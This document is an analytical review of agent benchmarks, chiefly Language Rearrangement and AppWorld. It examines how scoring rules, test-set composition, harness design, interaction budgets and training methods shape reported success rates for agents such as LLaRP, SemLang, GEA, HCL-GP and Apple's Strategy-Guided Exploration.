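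*EmbodiedBench* takes a middle course. It allows 30 steps and ends an episode after more than ten invalid actions, mainly to save computing time on hopeless attempts. These limits would still permit the blind search for a single apple, which involves at most nine failed attempts.

The second lenient rule is that the agent doesn't have to announce that it has finished. The simulator checks the goal after every action and ends the episode as a success as soon as the goal is met, so the agent doesn't need to know whether it has succeeded. This matters most for instructions like "Put all the apples in the fridge". A careful person would check the remaining tables for another apple before stopping, but an agent in Language Rearrangement passes once the last apple is in the fridge, even if it can't tell that there are no more. In AppWorld, an agent that declares completion too early fails.

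Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues also tried a stricter version without either rule. Any invalid action ends the episode, and the agent has to give a stop command, which counts as a failure if given before the goal is met. A new copy of LLaRP trained under these rules had an average success rate of 28% on the unseen test tasks, compared with 42% under the normal rules. The best of the other trained agents, which used an older type of network to choose its actions, fell from 25% to 12%.

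The experiment doesn't establish that a third of LLaRP's successes depended on the lenient rules, because the stricter version is much harder to learn. Most actions are invalid at any moment, so an agent that chooses at random has less than a 50% chance of getting through each turn without ending the episode, and less than a 2% chance of getting through six. Early in training, nearly all episodes end before the agent has done anything useful. After 700 million steps, over three times as many as in normal training, the agent was still improving.

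LLaRP solved 99% of the training instructions under the normal rules but only 56% under the stricter ones, so much of the fall on the test tasks probably comes from unfinished training. The 28% comes from a single training run, whereas the 42% is an average of three. The experiment changed both rules at once, so it can't show which matters more.

The fall was also uneven. On instructions that describe a situation instead of naming an object, such as a request for something to fix a loose screw, the success rate fell only from 34% under the normal rules to 32% under the stricter ones. This is probably because LLaRP's main difficulty there is working out which object the speaker wants, and choosing the wrong one leads to failure under either set of rules. With one training run, a difference this small could easily be chance.

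### Planning without motor control

Language Rearrangement mostly tests whether an agent can understand the request, search the house efficiently, remember what it has seen and choose a sensible next step. The skills handle everything physical, so the robot never drops an object, bumps into a table or stops slightly too far from a counter. If a skill would cause a collision, the simulator treats it as invalid and the robot stays where it is.

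Those physical details are a large part of the difficulty for a real robot. Szot, Clegg and colleagues trained separate skills with realistic control of the arm and base, and found what they call hand-off problems, in which one skill leaves the robot badly placed for the next. The robot might stop at a poor angle to the counter, open a drawer only partway, or knock away an object it needs later. Instant skills can't cause such problems, because each one ends in the intended state.

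AI Habitat's *Habitat Rearrangement Challenge 2022* (2022) shows how hard the physical part was for the methods of the time. It used the same robot model and apartment layouts, but entrants had to control the arm and base directly. In the easier of its two tracks, every container was already open and the robot received the exact position of the object and its destination, so it didn't have to search or interpret an instruction. The best entry moved a single object successfully in 64% of episodes, and the second best in 30%.

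A high score in Language Rearrangement doesn't mean a physical robot would succeed as often, because the robot's skills would sometimes fail even when the agent chose the right ones.

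## Ten tests of new houses, wordings and goals in Language Rearrangement

Language Rearrangement's 1,000 test tasks fall into ten sets of about 100 each, and all of them use new houses. One set repeats instructions from training. Five reword familiar goals, and four require what Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues class as new behaviour, meaning that the right actions differ from those in training. The last column of the table gives the success rate of LLaRP, the agent they trained, averaged over three training runs.

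| Test set | Group | Example | What is new | LLaRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New houses | | "Find an apple and put it away in the fridge" | Only the layout | 96% |
| Rephrasing | Wording | "In the fridge, stow an apple" | The order of the nouns, and synonyms for the verbs | 92% |
| Context | Wording | "Bring me something to pour hot coffee into" | A situation replaces the object's name | 34% |
| Irrelevant text | Wording | "There is a pear on the counter. Put an apple in the fridge" | A sentence that the agent should ignore | 32% |
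| Descriptions | Wording | "Find the round red fruit and put it in the fridge" | Each object has only one name in training | 26% |
| Spatial relations | Wording | "Move an apple to the right of the left counter" | No training instruction uses spatial relations | 8% |
| Novel objects | Behaviour | "Find an orange and put it away in the fridge" | Simple fetching tasks in training leave out five objects | 95% |
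| Three objects | Behaviour | "Put an apple, a pear and a banana in the fridge" | Training tasks involve at most two objects | 47% |
| Conditionals | Behaviour | "If the fridge is open, move an apple to the sink, otherwise move a pear there" | No training instruction contains an "if" | 39% |
| All of an object | Behaviour | "Put all the apples in the fridge" | No training instruction uses "all" | 0% |

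LLaRP's trained output module converts the internal state of a frozen language model, LLaMA-7B, directly into a probability for each of the 70 skills, so LLaRP acts without generating text. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues froze the language model because further training can damage its language ability.

### Where the training routine breaks down

In training, LLaRP mostly learned to find a named object and take it to a named place. It scores above 90% on the three test sets where this routine still works: new houses, rephrasing and novel objects. In the other seven sets, the routine is not enough or the instruction makes it harder to apply, and LLaRP scores below 50%.

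With three objects, LLaRP typically fails by moving only two, the most it had to move in training. With descriptions, it succeeds on some fruits but wanders at random when asked for the "yellow round fruit" (a lemon) or the "purple fruit" (a plum). In the context set, it can find a screwdriver for a loose screw, but never picks up the right object when someone wants to play a sport or clean up a spill. Each of these sets uses only a handful of descriptions or situations, so LLaRP's 34% on context probably means that it copes with some situations and almost never with others, not that it has a 34% chance of understanding any new situation.

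The fridge is open in half of the conditional episodes, so an agent that ignored the condition and always moved the first object named would choose correctly half the time. LLaRP scores only 39%. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues report that it doesn't check whether the fridge is open. In one of their examples of success, the agent moves a pear to the sink, which is correct because the fridge is closed, but it never looked at the fridge.

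The 0% for "all of an object" is harder to explain. Each house has one or two objects of the named kind. An agent that read "all the apples" as "an apple" would pass in houses with only one apple, so it should succeed fairly often. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues describe the agent failing to pick up the second object, but that wouldn't explain failures in houses with only one. Perhaps nearly all the test houses have two, or the unfamiliar wording confuses the agent from the start. LLaRP can occasionally do the task, since the paper shows an episode in which it moves one apple, keeps searching, and finds and moves another.

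### Agents with less language, or no sight

The strongest of the other trained agents, LSTM-Flan, also uses a language model, but only to compress the instruction into a single list of numbers. An LSTM, an older type of network with a fixed-size memory, then chooses the actions. Overall, LSTM-Flan scores 25% and LLaRP 42%. They score almost the same in new houses (95% and 96%), and LSTM-Flan is only moderately worse on rephrasing (85%) and novel objects (83%). It falls much further behind on irrelevant text (5%), conditionals (10%) and three objects (19%).

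Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues argue that letting the language model choose the actions matters especially for new behaviour. As evidence, they write that LSTM-Flan does worse on new behaviour than on new wording, but in their results it does better on new behaviour (28%) than on new wording (23%). LLaRP leads LSTM-Flan by 17 points on new behaviour and 15 on new wording, so its advantage seems about equal in both.

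There is better evidence that prior training on text helps. A smaller network with LLaRP's design but no such training learned to solve 90% of the training instructions, yet its total on the unseen sets was only 17%. It scored 59% on rephrasing, where only the wording is new. Replacing LLaMA-7B with the larger LLaMA-13B raised LLaRP's total from 42% to 46%, though in a single training run.

Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues also tested language models with no training on the household tasks. The version of ChatGPT that worked without images solved 52% of the episodes in new houses. LLaMA-65B solved 41% with even less information, since it wrote a complete plan before the episode began and got no feedback.

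So the new-houses set is a weak test of vision. One reason is that the navigation skill works by name. "Go to the fridge" takes the robot to the fridge wherever the fridge is, so a new layout changes what the camera sees but not which actions are correct. Many instructions also name the object's starting place, so the robot doesn't need to search for it.

The published efficiency scores suggest that ChatGPT did little searching in the episodes it solved. An episode solved in n steps earns 1 − n/32, and a failure earns 0. ChatGPT's average score in new houses was 0.45. Dividing by its success rate of 0.52 gives about 0.87 per success, which corresponds to between four and five steps. Going to an object, picking it up, going to its destination and putting it down takes four.

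LLaRP's 96% is still far above 52%. The camera presumably accounts for some of the difference, but LLaRP also had 200 million steps of practice, while ChatGPT had none. A version of LLaRP trained without a camera would separate the two explanations, but Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues don't report one.

ChatGPT scored 24% on descriptions, almost the same as LLaRP's 26%, although it was far worse at ordinary tasks. LLaRP's language model, LLaMA-7B, surely also contains the knowledge that a round red fruit is probably an apple, so LLaRP seems to make poor use of its language model's knowledge. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that a possible cause is the new output module, which has to learn the meaning of every skill from scratch and may therefore keep the agent from using some of that knowledge.

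### What the 42% averages

LLaRP's total of 42% is the average of nine sets. It leaves out the new-houses set, where the instructions are the same as in training. (The rounded scores in the table give 41.4%, and the difference is probably due to rounding.)

This average depends heavily on which sets it includes:

| Sets in the average | LLaRP |
|---|---|
| The standard nine | 42% |
| The standard nine plus new houses | 47% |
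| The standard nine without spatial relations | 46% |
| The standard nine without rephrasing and novel objects | 27% |

The rephrasing and novel objects sets together account for half of LLaRP's total. Weighting each set equally is reasonable, but it doesn't reflect how often people would make each kind of request. A household robot would probably receive far more rephrased requests than conditional ones.

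Totals from different studies are therefore comparable only if they cover the same sets. *EmbodiedBench* draws 50 tasks from each of six sets. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues tested their 2026 agents only in new houses, so their scores are better compared with LLaRP's 96% than with its 42%.

### Unable, or not taught?

An agent that scores low on an unseen set may still be able to learn the task with more training. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues generated 10,000 episodes with three objects and trained LLaRP further on them. LLaRP's success rate rose to nearly 100% within 500,000 steps, or 0.25% of its original training. LSTM-Flan, which had started from 19%, reached the same level in about 1.5 million steps.

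Both agents could evidently carry three objects, and their networks had enough memory to do it, but training had never required them to continue after the second. The original 47% and 19% are useful measures of how far the agents extended their training without help, but they don't measure what the agents can do. For someone who wants a working robot and can generate more tasks, how quickly the agents learn from further training may matter more.

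The near-perfect success rate comes from the extra training itself, so it doesn't show whether the agents would then manage four objects. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues also didn't repeat the experiment with the other sets. "All" might take much longer to learn than moving a third object, because the agent has to keep searching without knowing whether anything is left to find, whereas moving a third object extends a routine it already has.

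### Is new behaviour separate from new wording?

The wording and behaviour groups are less distinct than their names suggest. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a later study, uses the same tests and keeps the two groups, so this also affects how to read newer results.

The three-object set fits its label well, because its instructions use ordinary words but require the agent to do more than it ever did in training. The label fits conditionals much less clearly. Understanding "if" and checking whether the fridge is open are new, but the agent then only has to move one object to one place, as in training. Similarly, if a house contains only one apple, "put all the apples in the fridge" requires the same actions as "put an apple in the fridge".

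The novel objects test requires almost no new behaviour, since its five objects presumably appear in training tasks other than simple fetching, such as swapping two objects. LLaRP's output module has a separate output for each skill and starts with no information about which one picks up a mug, so it could hardly reach 95% on this test with skills it had never used in training.

Spatial relations raise the opposite problem. They count as new wording, since the goal of putting an apple in the sink is familiar. But to work out that "the right of the left counter" means the sink, the agent needs more than skill at paraphrasing. It has to know how the furniture in this particular house is arranged.

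The scores don't support a sharp division either. LLaRP averages 45% on new behaviour and 38% on new wording, so it does slightly better on the supposedly deeper kind of generalization. Within each group, its scores range from below 10% to above 90%. A set's label is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, and the group averages mostly reflect which sets are in each group.

### Later scores on the same sets

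In *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues at Apple and Georgia Tech (2024) tried a different way of connecting a language model to the skills. The model chose a skill by writing its name, such as "pick apple", and a filter blocked anything that wasn't a valid skill. This method, SemLang, needs no new output module, so the model can use what it has already learned about the words. SemLang scored 51% in total.

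The written actions may not account for all of the nine-point gain over LLaRP. The study's 42% for an output module matches LLaRP's original results on each test set, so it was probably copied from them. SemLang uses a different model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had already learned to interpret images. It also received sharper camera images, and its training adjusted part of the language model.

A better-controlled comparison within the study used the same model but had it write meaningless strings of digits instead of the skills' names. This version reached only 27%. But it had also learned less by then, solving 72% of the training instructions compared with SemLang's 94%, so slower learning explains some of the gap.

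Later that year, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model, GEA, to control robot arms, play video games, use phone apps and do household tasks in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*. GEA first imitated successful episodes, including 150,000 that LLaRP had produced in Language Rearrangement, one for each training instruction. It scored 15.5% after this stage, and reinforcement learning then raised the score to 50%.

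Successful episodes contain few examples of recovering from a mistake, which is one reason to expect imitation to fall short. But the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning, because the agent's memory changed too. GEA used the last few camera images during imitation, but 16 during reinforcement learning on these tasks. The extra images could make a large difference when the agent has to remember which tables it has already searched.

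The most recent scores in the table below are for VEGAS, the agent from *Think Twice, Act Once*, which uses a verifier to help select each action. These scores come from Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results.

| Test set | LLaRP | SemLang | GEA | VEGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 92% | 92% | 84% | 99% |
| Context | 34% | 46% | 34% | 52% |
| Irrelevant text | 32% | 66% | 86% | 92% |
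| Descriptions | 26% | 31% | 16% | 62% |
| Spatial relations | 8% | 0% | 0% | not listed |
| Novel objects | 95% | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| Three objects | 47% | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| Conditionals | 39% | 46% | 52% | 48% |
| All of an object | 0% | 2% | 0% | 34% |
| Average of all nine | 42% | 51% | 50% | |
| Average without spatial relations | 46% | 58% | 56% | 71% |

Wizwand's average of 71% for VEGAS covers only eight sets, so it should be compared with 58% for SemLang, not 51%. If VEGAS solved none of the spatial tasks, its average over nine sets would be 63%.

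SemLang and GEA have nearly the same total score, but GEA is 20 points better at ignoring irrelevant text and SemLang is 15 points better with descriptions. Both improved on LLaRP mainly in the tests with irrelevant text and three objects. They made the large gain on three objects without any three-object training tasks in Language Rearrangement, which is further evidence that LLaRP's 47% didn't reflect a basic limit of such agents.

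VEGAS is the first of these agents to make real progress on "all of an object", scoring 34%. Wizwand also lists simpler versions built on the same family of models, Qwen-2.5-VL, which scored 17% on this set without written reasoning before acting and 25% with it. On three objects, written reasoning didn't help, with scores of 68% without it and 64% with it, and the whole gain came with the verifier. The kind of verifier matters, since an untrained one gave an overall average of 64%, compared with 65% for written reasoning alone.

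Scores on conditionals have improved much less. All four agents score between 39% and 52%, and none clearly beats the roughly 50% that an agent could get by ignoring the condition. Scoring the open-fridge and closed-fridge episodes separately would be more informative, because an agent that always moved the first object would score near 100% on one set and near 0% on the other.

Newer agents may even be worse at spatial relations, since SemLang and GEA solved none of these tasks, while the larger version of LLaRP solved 15%. In one task, SemLang was told to move a strawberry from the TV stand to the right of the left counter. The correct destination was the sink, but the agent put the strawberry on the right counter. This mistake is easy to make because the instruction contains the words "right" and "counter" but not "sink". Training also didn't teach the agent to avoid it, because no training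 instruction identifies one piece of furniture by its position relative to another.

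## AppWorld's test on unseen apps and what its scores depend on

AppWorld has two test sets, while Language Rearrangement spreads new houses, wordings and goals over ten. Test-Normal uses only apps from the training tasks, and Test-Challenge adds Amazon and Gmail. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent has to buy a coffee grinder on Amazon that fits a space of 6.3 by 6.3 inches and has a seller rating of at least 4.5. An agent trained on AppWorld has practised logging in and paging through results in other apps, but it has never searched Amazon.

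Almost every published agent does worse on Test-Challenge. Agents with no AppWorld training do worse on it too, so the gap isn't necessarily due to unfamiliar apps.

### Harder tasks as well as new apps

*HyperAgent* (2026) describes Test-Challenge tasks as needing longer and more complex interactions than Test-Normal tasks, and says they "may involve" unseen apps, so perhaps not all of them do. Test-Challenge also has a larger share of tasks from the hardest difficulty tier, 47% compared with 37%.

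Wang and colleagues break down the scores of two general models by tier. Both ran as plain ReAct agents, alternating between written reasoning and actions for up to 40 turns.

| Model and test set | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Test-Normal | 84.2% | 79.2% | 41.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1, Test-Challenge | 79.2% | 43.3% | 45.1% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Test-Normal | 89.5% | 75.0% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
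| DeepSeek-V3, Test-Challenge | 61.1% | 45.3% | 43.1% | 47.0% |

These percentages imply that Test-Challenge has 72, 150 and 195 tasks in the three tiers. If GPT-4.1 had kept its Test-Normal success rate in each tier, it would have scored

(72 × 84.2 + 150 × 79.2 + 195 × 41.3) / 417 = 62.3%

So the larger share of hard tasks explains only about 4 of the 16 points that GPT-4.1 lost and about 5 of the 22 that DeepSeek-V3 lost.

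The rest of the gap is in the two easier tiers. In tier 3, each model scored about the same on both test sets. In tier 2, both models scored at least 30 points lower on Test-Challenge, where their tier 2 scores were about the same as their tier 3 scores. The tier labels evidently don't mark the same difficulty in both sets.

Neither model was trained on AppWorld's tasks, so the absence of Amazon and Gmail from the training set can't explain why they did worse on tasks that use those apps. Those tasks must be harder, or the new apps' interfaces must be harder to use. A shopping request like the one for the coffee grinder combines several conditions, and missing any of them leads to the wrong purchase.

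A cleaner test would keep the task the same and change only the app. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) does this for agents that operate a phone's screen. It pairs 100 task templates with 52 apps, giving 520 combinations, and keeps a combination only if the goal stays the same, an equivalent program can check the result, and a person can complete the task. If the success rate then falls between apps, the change of app is the cause. AppWorld doesn't allow this comparison because it has only one shop and one email service.

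### Who has not seen the apps

For an agent trained on AppWorld, "unseen" apps are those that did not appear in its training tasks. The most informative comparison comes from *Explore More, Drift Less*, which used reinforcement learning to train the small open model Qwen3-14B on AppWorld's training tasks. With the same interaction budget before and after training, the model's TGC rose from 32.4% to 83.2% on Test-Normal and from 19.7% to 66.1% on Test-Challenge.

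Training raised the score by 51 points on Test-Normal and 46 points on Test-Challenge, so most of what the model learned was also useful on Test-Challenge. But training removed 75% of the failures on Test-Normal and only 58% of those on Test-Challenge. Unfamiliar apps may explain some of that difference, though harder tasks would also produce it.

The distinction between seen and unseen apps matters very little for a general model with no AppWorld training, because the simulated Venmo is as new to it as the simulated Gmail and it has to read the documentation for both. The only exception is if the harness contains a worked example or advice drawn from the training apps.

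A general model's training data may also have included AppWorld's tasks. AppWorld's public leaderboard stores agents' runs in encrypted form, presumably to reduce this risk. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page now offers decrypted records of which agent solved which task, along with the instructions. Newer models have had more opportunity to train on the test tasks, though this doesn't show that any have done so.

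The gap between an agent's Test-Normal and Test-Challenge scores is not enough to show whether it has overfitted to its training apps. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, eight trained agents score 17 to 29 points lower on Test-Challenge. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training, score 16 to 23 points lower.

Some newer systems let the agent practice with the new apps before the test. In *PREPING* (2026), an agent invents practice tasks and saves what it learns. One excerpt from its practice history records 27 recent uses of Amazon and four of Gmail. This is a sensible way to prepare an assistant for a new app, but a Test-Challenge score then measures how well the agent learns from its own practice. *DAEDALUS* (2026) also learns from tasks it creates, but it is tested on Test-Normal, where the apps are already familiar.

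### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, GPT-4o's best result was 48.8% on Test-Normal and 30.2% on Test-Challenge. Both figures are on Princeton University's leaderboard pages, *AppWorld Normal* and *AppWorld Challenge*. Wang and colleagues started from the GPT-4o result and ran six newer models in the plain ReAct agent. Their results are the best available measure of progress under roughly constant conditions.

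| Model | Version from | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 48.8% | 30.2% | 18.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 66.7% | 50.4% | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 72.6% | 49.4% | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 83.9% | 70.3% | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 61.9% | 52.5% | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 69.1% | 47.0% | 22.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82.1% | 81.1% | 1.0 |

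Scores improved quickly but unevenly. For example, GPT-5.1 scored lower on Test-Normal than the older GPT-4.1, possibly because Wang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning modes. The scores in the table therefore probably understate what some of these models can do.

Earlier models scored lower on Test-Challenge than on Test-Normal, but GPT-5.4 scored almost as high on Test-Challenge. It was slightly below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Test-Normal and 11 points above it on Test-Challenge.

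The trained Qwen3-14B shows the opposite pattern. It took first place on the public leaderboard in February 2026 with 86.9% on Test-Normal and 67.6% on Test-Challenge. It beat GPT-5.4's plain score by five points on Test-Normal, where the apps were familiar, but fell 13 points short on Test-Challenge, even though it had more turns. So for a small specialised model, Test-Challenge still provides information that Test-Normal doesn't.

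Stanford AIMS Lab's copy of the leaderboard data covers only eight models, among them GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of GPT-4o. Results for the strongest models mostly appear in separate papers, so the top score on the leaderboard isn't necessarily the best anyone has achieved.

### Writing one program for a whole scenario

The highest scores come from HCL-GP, a system that Sohrabi, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Reusing Policy Decompositions for Hierarchical Generalized Planning with LLM Agents*, built at IBM. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reached 98.2% on Test-Normal and 98.3% on Test-Challenge. It works on a whole scenario at once, in these steps:

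1. The model reads the instructions for all three variants and identifies the common procedure and the details that vary, such as names and amounts.
2. The system retrieves the 20 most relevant functions from a library of saved code, along with the 20 most relevant APIs.
3. The model writes one Python program that takes the varying details as inputs.
4. The system runs the program on every variant. AppWorld's checker compares the results with the goal conditions and reports success or failure.
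5. If a variant fails, the model uses the verdict and any error messages to revise the program, for up to three rounds.
6. After a success, the model splits the program into reusable functions and adds them to the library. From time to time it merges similar ones, so that separate functions for logging in to the phone and to Venmo become a single login function.

HCL-GP has two large advantages over an ordinary AppWorld agent, which sees one variant, gets one attempt and never learns whether it succeeded. Seeing three variants side by side helps the model work out what the request has in common across users. Chen and colleagues explain that AppWorld generates each scenario from a template with blanks. HCL-GP can largely reconstruct that template by comparing the instructions.

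HCL-GP's second advantage is that it uses the scoring tests to guide its revisions. This resembles pass@k, except that HCL-GP can also learn from each failure. A person asking an assistant to pay a friend has no such tests to give it. The closest real-world equivalent is probably a developer who writes a program for a recurring job and has tests to run it against.

HCL-GP's scores therefore don't show that Sonnet 4.6 is 14 points better than Sonnet 4.5, which scored 83.9% on Test-Normal. HCL-GP's scenario score also almost equals its task score because, under this protocol, one program usually handles all three variants or none.

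The agent in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* gets a milder form of help. It reuses its saved functions within a scenario, and by default it receives the test set's scenario labels. In real use, an assistant would have to work out which past requests resemble the new one.

Sohrabi and colleagues measured the contribution of the library by removing it:

| Model | Library | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge |
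|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 96.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | No | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 62.5% | 41.0% |

The open model GPT-OSS 120B relied almost entirely on the library. Its starting library contained 159 functions that Claude had produced while solving the 30 training scenarios, so the 62.5% score is partly due to Claude.

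Sohrabi and colleagues take Sonnet 4.6's 15-point gain on Test-Challenge as evidence that functions learned in familiar apps transfer to new ones. But the gain could also come from functions learned during the test. The library keeps growing as the test runs, so once the system has solved one Amazon scenario, it can reuse that code in the next. On Test-Challenge it used 638 functions that it had learned during the test, and about 11% of these were used in more than one scenario, compared with 1.5% on Test-Normal. Some of the reused functions are probably for Amazon or Gmail, which would make those apps more familiar as the test went on. Freezing the library at the start of the test would separate the two explanations, but Sohrabi and colleagues compare only a growing library with no library.

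HCL-GP completed 55 of the 56 scenarios in Test-Normal and 136 of the 139 in Test-Challenge, so a language model can satisfy AppWorld's tests in nearly every scenario. This doesn't prove that all the tests are fair, because a system that learns whether it passed can adapt to a quirk that an ordinary agent couldn't anticipate. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) excludes two of the development set's 57 tasks because of bugs in their definitions.

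How much scores can still improve therefore depends on the protocol. HCL-GP leaves about 2% of tasks unsolved. With one attempt at each task, GPT-5.4 in the plain ReAct agent leaves 18% unsolved on Test-Normal and 19% on Test-Challenge. Newer models would probably leave fewer. AppWorld is still useful for comparing small models or training methods, but its scores probably can't differ much between the strongest models.

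### The same model in different harnesses

Scores already depended heavily on agent design in the 2024 leaderboard. GPT-4o's scores across four designs ranged from 32.1% to 48.8% on Test-Normal and from 18.0% to 30.2% on Test-Challenge. With its weakest design, GPT-4o scored slightly lower on Test-Normal than the older GPT-4 Turbo did with its best. More expensive runs didn't always score higher. GPT-4o's best run on Test-Normal cost $122, while its second best cost $225 and scored 44.6%.

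Newer models' scores still depend on the harness. Sohrabi and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 61% of tasks in a ReAct agent, 66% in Claude Code and 70% in Smolagents, where the model acts by writing code.

Even a few lines of advice can help. Wang and colleagues added five short templates to the prompt for GPT-5.1, and its score on Test-Normal rose from 61.9% to 67.9%. The templates tell the agent to:

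- keep requesting pages until one is empty
- inspect data before acting on it
- check the answer before submitting it
- follow the standard login procedure
- identify people through the phone's contacts, by email address or phone number and never by name alone.

A competent programmer would do most of this anyway, but Wang and colleagues wrote the templates partly by studying failures on the training tasks, so the templates also contain some knowledge of AppWorld.

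Longer lists of advice can lower scores, especially on Test-Challenge. In a method called ACE, a language model writes rules based on its experience with the training tasks. The rules raised GPT-5.1's score on Test-Normal by 5.4 points but lowered its score on Test-Challenge by 2.6. The same method raised DeepSeek-V3's scores by 8.9 points on Test-Normal and 16.1 on Test-Challenge.

In the coffee grinder task, the agent failed when given the full set of rules. Rules about checking Spotify playback and checking side effects distracted it, and it ignored the size limit. It succeeded after Wang and colleagues removed those two rules. It had also failed with no rules, so the remaining ones seem to have helped.

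Wang and colleagues left out random subsets of the rules on 15 development tasks and recorded which omissions helped or hurt. For each test task, they then dropped the rules that had done harm on similar development tasks. With this selection, the templates and some rewriting of the rules, GPT-5.1 scored 77.4% on Test-Normal and 66.4% on Test-Challenge. Without any change to the model, these scores are about 15 points higher than the plain agent's on each set, a gain nearly as large as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

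A harness can also change the two AppWorld scores by very different amounts. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) gave a GPT-4.1 agent guidelines drawn from earlier runs. On Test-Normal, its TGC rose from 69.6% to 73.2%, while its SGC rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. That is six more tasks but eight more scenarios. Each newly completed scenario needs at least one extra success, so the agent must also have lost at least two tasks elsewhere. The guidelines made its successes more consistent within scenarios but only slightly more numerous.

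### More turns and more text

*Explore More, Drift Less* tested the same trained Qwen3-14B with two interaction budgets. The smaller, also used in training, allowed 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens, and the larger allowed 100 turns and about 61,000. Each score below is the average of four attempts per task.

| Model and test set | 50 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, Test-Normal | 79.5% | 83.2% |
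| Trained, Test-Challenge | 54.6% | 66.1% |
| Untrained, Test-Normal | 22.8% | 32.4% |

Raising the limit from 50 to 100 turns removed a quarter of the trained model's failures on Test-Challenge. Apart from the hardest tier, tasks with unseen apps gained the most, presumably because the agent needs more turns to read documentation and correct mistakes in those tasks. The untrained model gained almost ten points on Test-Normal, but with 100 turns it still scored far below the trained model with 50.

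The turn limit was probably more restrictive than the text limit. During training, attempts averaged 42.5 turns, close to the maximum of 50, while only 0.18% reached the text limit. This pattern may not hold for test tasks, particularly those with new apps.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the larger-budget runs also used a lower temperature, which makes a model's choices less varied. That alone could have raised the average score. But the share of Test-Challenge tasks that the trained model solved at least once in four attempts also rose, from 67.7% to 82.5%. Less varied attempts would normally lower this share, so the extra turns and text probably account for much of the improvement.

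Studies also differ in how they score an agent that runs out of turns. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* counts this as a failure, while *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* still runs the tests and applies no extra penalty. Under the second rule, an agent that had already made all the right changes could presumably still pass.

Server faults can also affect scores. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, a failed or timed-out call to the AppWorld server leads to a restart and a fresh attempt, up to five times. The developers of the trained Qwen3-14B agent found that an unreliable server had silently corrupted episodes during their early training runs, which levelled off at a TGC of about 47%. After they stabilised the server, similar runs reached 73% to 74%. A difference that large could easily be mistaken for the effect of a better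 training method.

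## Apple's 2026 exploration study: training and testing on filtered tasks

Unlike most of the studies described so far, the one by Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues at Apple used both AppWorld and Language Rearrangement. It also used a phone-control benchmark and a collection of coding problems. The researchers asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a small language model to solve tasks it never solved before, or only makes it more reliable on tasks it already solved sometimes. They picked tasks of a suitable difficulty for their models, so their scores cover only parts of AppWorld and Language Rearrangement.

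### Varying the plan instead of the action

When training compares the attempts in a rollout group, the model learns nothing from a task until at least one attempt succeeds. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of including a success. Raising the model's temperature varies the attempts more, but often in ways that don't matter. For example, a phone agent might tap the same button in 16 slightly different places.

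Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE), proposed by Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, varies the agent's plans instead. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy describing what it will do next. It generates the strategy at a high temperature (1.2 in most environments) and the rest of its output, including the action, at a lower one (0.7). The strategies therefore differ a lot between attempts, while the agent carries out each one with less randomness.

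One of the phone tasks is to create a note whose name ends in ".txt" in an app that uses ".md" by default. Only a dropdown menu changes the ending, but the small model that Apple's researchers trained often types ".txt" into the name instead. The researchers sampled 16 actions from the same screen. The taps landed in slightly different places on the file ending with ordinary sampling, but spread over the whole dialogue box with SGE, and some of those hit the dropdown menu.

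SGE also feeds earlier attempts back to the model during training. The prompt has a 25% chance of including the strategies from a failed attempt at the same task, which the model then has to improve on. At other times, the prompt may include a successful attempt as inspiration, with a probability of 50% in AppWorld and 10% in the other environments. In one coding problem, two people can move only to taller buildings further right, and the program has to find the first building where they can meet. In a failed attempt, the model had considered only buildings to the right of both people. When it reviewed that strategy, it noticed that one of them might already be at the meeting place.

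The strategy prompt alone made little difference, so Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues gave it to every method they compared. Comparing SGE with GRPO, a common training method, therefore measures the effect of the mixed temperatures and the feedback from earlier attempts. The team also tuned the shared training settings on GRPO, which should make the comparison fair to it. During testing, the agent gets no feedback from earlier attempts.

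The AppWorld experiments used a model that reasons at length before it acts, and treated all of this reasoning as the strategy, so almost everything except the code was sampled at the high temperature. This makes the AppWorld results weaker evidence that the benefit comes from short, explicit plans.

Experiments on very hard coding problems suggest that each part of SGE contributes. Using either temperature alone for the whole output worked worse than mixing the two, and removing the failed strategies hurt performance more than removing the successful ones. Model size also matters. A model with 600 million parameters solved almost none of these problems with or without SGE, probably because it couldn't produce useful strategies to choose from.

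### Which tasks they kept

| Environment | Model trained | Training tasks | Test tasks | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Qwen3-8B | 36 | 57 | Easiest tier only |
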